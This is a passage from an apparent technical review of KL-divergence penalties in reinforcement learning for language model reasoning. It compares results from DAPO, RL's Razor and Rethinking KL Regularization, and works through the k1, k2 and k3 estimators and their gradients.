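Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a verifier removes the main reason for the penalty, since its checks stay reliable however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation of running the reference model. Their recipe raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3% in 27 hours on eight GPUs. The result shows that a model can improve without the penalty, but they never trained with a positive $\beta$, so we can't tell whether removing it helped.

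Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, drop the penalty for a different reason. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves a long way from its starting point, so they see no need to restrict it. Their method took Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. They divide this gain among five changes. Skipping prompts on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong added the most, at 8 points. Removing the penalty is not among the five, so its effect is unknown. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long responses, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty.

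Controlled comparisons are more informative. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with KL penalty coefficients $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, on both mathematics and college science questions outside the training data. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run without a KL penalty did best.

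*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training without a penalty to training at $\beta=0.5$. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Model and type of benchmark | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 19.0% | 41.4% | 29.6% |
| 7B, general reasoning | 15.4% | 54.1% | 24.5% |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 16.0% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
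| 1.5B, general reasoning | 3.3% | 28.7% | 6.8% |

Here the penalty held general abilities down, though one might expect it to protect them. The smaller untrained model scored 3.5% on a multiple-choice science test, far below chance, so it probably often failed to answer in the expected form. A strong penalty may have preserved this habit by keeping the trained model close to the untrained one.

All these penalties are strong by the standards of reasoning runs. With a 0/1 reward and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy's odds of success are only 7.4 times the reference policy's, so the formula predicts some loss of accuracy. At $\beta=0.001$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, so any harm must come from the way training proceeds.

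*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to separate the useful part of the penalty from the part that lowers accuracy. It splits the KL divergence into three terms, which cover the overall success rate, the mix of correct responses and the mix of incorrect responses. Its method, CoKL, penalises only changes to the mix of correct responses. At every positive $\beta$, the best policy is then the filtered model, which is always correct and keeps the reference model's ratios among correct responses. Under the ordinary penalty, the best policy always gives some incorrect responses. In experiments on models of several sizes, the paper reports a better balance between learning a new task and keeping old abilities.

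### When a penalty still helps

In large runs, some machines often generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown this way, with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but a small one ($\beta=0.005$) stabilised it with either of two suitable implementations. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly on MATH. The penalty is useful here even though the verifier is reliable, presumably because it limits how far the policy drifts from the versions that generated its data.

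Models that use tools have made this problem more pressing. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the software that generates its responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have responded by limiting drift from the sampling policy rather than by bringing back the penalty for leaving the reference model. GLM-5's developers removed that penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In work on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command line, the lecturer and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on $\beta=0$. Instability grew once tasks went past ten turns and did not occur below five.

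The replacement methods discard the training signal from tokens whose probabilities under the sampling and training policies differ too much. One of them, DPPO, measures the mismatch by the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a token's probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, but the distribution has hardly changed.

### Does on-policy training stay close by itself?

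Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning stays near the starting model even without a KL penalty. At each step, the model samples from its own distribution, and training makes the successful samples more likely. Keeping only the correct samples gives the always-correct policy closest to the current one. Repeatedly fitting the network to this target moves the model towards full accuracy in short steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the starting model $\pi_0$, among those the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards the distribution of its examples, however far that is from the starting model.

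The theorem describes an idealised policy gradient. In the previous section, ordinary gradient ascent turned the 4:1 ratio of answers A and B into 88:1. An always-correct policy with that ratio is 2.48 nats from the reference model, while the filtered model, the closest always-correct policy, is 2.30 nats away. Ordinary training therefore ends less than 0.2 nats further from the reference model than the closest policy does. Because this difference is so small, staying close to the reference model does not protect variety. The theorem's other main condition, that any mixture of two representable policies is also representable, does not generally hold for a neural network.

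Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, using dozens of settings for each, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, scores on those benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, similar gains on the new task came with large drops in those scores, and in mathematics even small gains came with large drops. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same contrast.

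To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO learns from the model's own right and wrong answers, while a simpler method learns only from its right ones. Both caused similarly little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which use responses from other sources, caused more, although SimPO also learns from wrong answers. This is good evidence that sampling from the current policy matters more for limiting forgetting than learning from mistakes.

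Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small task in which a network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming a digit. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were fully accurate. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on this task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on a second task, compared with 34–58% for measures of change in the network's weights. In the language models it accounted for 71%. They then worked out which fully accurate labelling was closest to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how close the trained network stays to the original, and reinforcement learning does not find the closest solution.

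The KL divergence that better predicts forgetting is measured in the opposite direction from the one in the theorem, and it can be infinite even when the theorem's divergence is small. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the better predictor is small, although both directions predicted forgetting well on the digit task, where the theorem's direction accounted for 93% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-sized models or training on responses from older policies, and they have no explanation for how divergence on one task harms performance on another.

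Reinforcement learning moves the model less far from its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does for the same accuracy, but it can still move it far if the task requires it. The *DAPO* argument is therefore compatible with *RL's Razor*. The RLHF Book shows one run of OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty ($\beta=0$) in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses, while the reward kept rising.

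### Early stopping and clipping

Stopping a run early can partly replace the KL penalty. On the idealised path described in the section on reasoning, a run without a penalty reaches the tilted distribution for $\beta=1/t$ at time $t$. A model trained at $\beta=0$ can therefore still be a tilted version of its reference model, with the length of training setting the strength of the tilt instead of the penalty. Real runs follow this path only loosely, because ordinary gradients change the relative probabilities of correct answers and some prompts improve faster than others.

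Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch of responses, but the changes can add up over a run. With the usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.5 in about 22 batches, and a long run has many more than that. Yu and colleagues point out that clipping mainly restricts rare tokens, since a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. They raised the upper threshold to 0.28, at which the rise from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 16 batches. Entropy stayed higher, and the AIME score rose by 2 points.

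If a program makes only one update per batch, the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. The ratio of their probabilities is then exactly 1, and clipping has no effect. Shah and colleagues' main comparisons used one update per batch, so clipping can't explain why their models did well with little or no KL penalty.

### Three ways to estimate the divergence

For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. The three common estimators of the divergence are

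$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

Averaged over responses from the policy, $k_1$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by definition. So does $k_3$, because the average of $u$ is 1 for any ordinary language model, but $k_2$ generally does not. Of the three, only $k_1$ can be negative for an individual response.

Developers often choose $k_3$ because its values vary less from sample to sample, but that is true only when the two distributions are similar. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on a bell curve a fifth as wide as the reference curve, where the true divergence was 1.134. Over four trials of 10,000 samples each, the average of $k_1$ ranged from 1.126 to 1.135, and that of $k_3$ from 0.66 to 0.98.

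An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give a wrong gradient. When training changes the policy, an estimator's average changes because each response gets a different value and appears with a different frequency. The correct gradient is the sum of these two effects. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the change in values, while putting it in the reward captures only the change in frequencies, because each value is then treated as a fixed number.

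In the yes/no example, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5. Suppose one adjustable number, the log-odds of "yes", controls the policy. The true divergence is 0.368 nats and its gradient is 0.198. The gradient is positive, so the penalty pulls the probability of "yes" back towards 0.5.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when in the reward | Gradient when in the loss |
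|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k₂ | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k₃ | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

PPO puts $k_1$ in the reward, which is correct. In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average, because the reference model's probability does not depend on the policy's parameters and so drops out of the gradient. $k_2$ gives the wrong value for the divergence but the right gradient in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove this in general, treating a whole response as one action. Programs usually compute the estimators token by token, and $k_2$ then omits the effect of an early token on the divergence of later ones.

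With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign. The value of $k_3$ is 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no", so the penalty falls mostly on "no", which the policy has already made too rare, and therefore pushes the policy further from the reference model.

### The objective that GRPO follows

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. The gradient of 0.400 in the table equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL from the previous section. For single-token answers, on-policy GRPO with plain rewards therefore moves toward the forward-KL optimum, which had 78% accuracy in the earlier example instead of 86%.

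For longer responses, Shah and colleagues show that $k_3$ in the loss applies a forward KL to each token, given the text that the policy has written so far. Training can then change the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers, which the tilted distribution keeps at their reference values. Suppose that A and B each have a reference probability of 10% and all other answers are wrong. A is a single token, while B is a token with a probability of 40% followed by one with a probability of 25%. At $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives both answers 20.2%. With $k_3$ in the loss, plain rewards and no division by length, training settles at slightly different probabilities, 22.7% for A and 21.3% for B.

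The two penalties differ most when the policy has moved far from the reference. If a response's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5, the correct penalty pushes it back down with a weight of 6.2, while $k_3$ in the loss does so with a weight of about 1. If the probability has instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, both push it back up, with weights of about 6.2 and 499. As Liu, Liu and colleagues note, $k_3$ therefore only weakly restrains responses that have become common, and it can cause very large updates when the policy samples a very rare one.

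### Estimators in real training

Shah and colleagues tried $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at all four values of $\beta$, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attribute this to high bias and variance, but a more specific cause may be the wrong sign shown in the yes/no example. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four values and Qwen at $\beta=1$. The gradient of this term averages zero but still adds noise to each update. Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that $k_1$ in the loss did not work as a penalty. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% on mathematics with it and 41.4% with no penalty, and it drifted further from the reference model late in training.

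Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but Shah and colleagues found that $k_1$ in the reward scored higher at $\beta=0.05$. In relative terms, Qwen's scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on the science questions, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss gives a correct gradient, and in a further test with Qwen these versions also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

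Liu, Liu and colleagues got a slightly different result at $\beta=0.5$. They compared $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss, of which $k_2$ has the correct gradient when each response is one action. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.6% with $k_2$ and 31.4% with $k_3$, although $k_2$ gave steadier training and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The smaller model scored about the same with both.

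The two studies do not contradict each other, because a correct gradient optimises the penalised objective, which is not the same as accuracy. A correctly computed penalty can lower a benchmark score by keeping the model close to the reference policy. The same $\beta$ also gives penalties of different strength depending on the estimator, so comparing estimators at equal $\beta$ does not separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. A fairer test would adjust $\beta$ until the runs reached the same divergence. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation of their result in the models' entropy and forward KL, and found none.

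### Correcting for older responses

When PPO reuses responses from an older policy, its probability ratio corrects for the difference between that policy and the current one. With $k_1$ in the reward, the penalty is part of the advantage, so the ratio corrects it too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's separate KL term is not multiplied by this ratio.

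Suppose the policy in the yes/no example generated its responses when "yes" had a probability of 0.8, and that probability has since risen to 0.9. Without the correction, the average gradient of $k_3$ in the loss is 0.756, nearly four times the true value of 0.198. The old policy gave "no" twice as often as the current one, and "no" has a much larger gradient than "yes".

Multiplying $k_3$ by the probability ratio, and letting the gradient pass through the ratio, restores the correct gradient of exactly 0.198, because the weighted average is then the true divergence under the current policy. This also removes the bias in fully on-policy training. The ratio equals 1 there, but it still changes with the parameters, and that change supplies the missing term in the gradient.

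The correction is harder for long responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Programs therefore use token ratios, which are less noisy but do not give the exact gradient for the whole response. Shah and colleagues note that in such training none of the four combinations they tested is unbiased.

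Zhang and colleagues built the correction into a family of methods called RPG and trained Qwen models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. With a context of 8,000 tokens, one version with a reverse KL penalty scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 50.7% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps. DAPO scored 54.4% and 44.7%, and GRPO 37.5% and 33.5%. We can't credit the correction alone for the improvement, because RPG also uses DAPO's choice of prompts, clips differently and regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. Because the reference model keeps being replaced, the penalty mostly limits how far the policy has moved recently, much as in the newer methods for tool use.

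### Explanations at β = 0 and with a biased gradient

Explanations based on the reward can still hold without a KL penalty. On the idealised path, training time replaces $1/\beta$ in the tilted formula. Accuracy still follows an S-shaped curve, and traits that go with high reward still become more common. The odds of a right second answer still rise by the same factor whether the first answer was right or wrong. But accuracy no longer has a ceiling, the growth of rare responses is no longer limited to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the shortfall identity no longer applies.

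The argument that revision satisfies detailed balance is more fragile. Even if the pretrained model satisfies it, the trained model is guaranteed to do so only if training has tilted the response distribution by the same amount for every prompt. The penalised optimum meets this condition because $\beta$ is the same for all prompts, but a run without a penalty may not meet it if training stops when it has progressed further on some prompts than on others.

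With a biased gradient, the result depends on the implementation. Putting $k_1$ in the loss is equivalent to setting $\beta=0$ and adding noise. With $k_3$ in the loss, better responses still gain probability and the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but the odds of success no longer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The formula for imitating a different penalty by mixing two models relies on that exponential, so it is no longer justified either. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model, so the tilted distribution explains nothing about the result.
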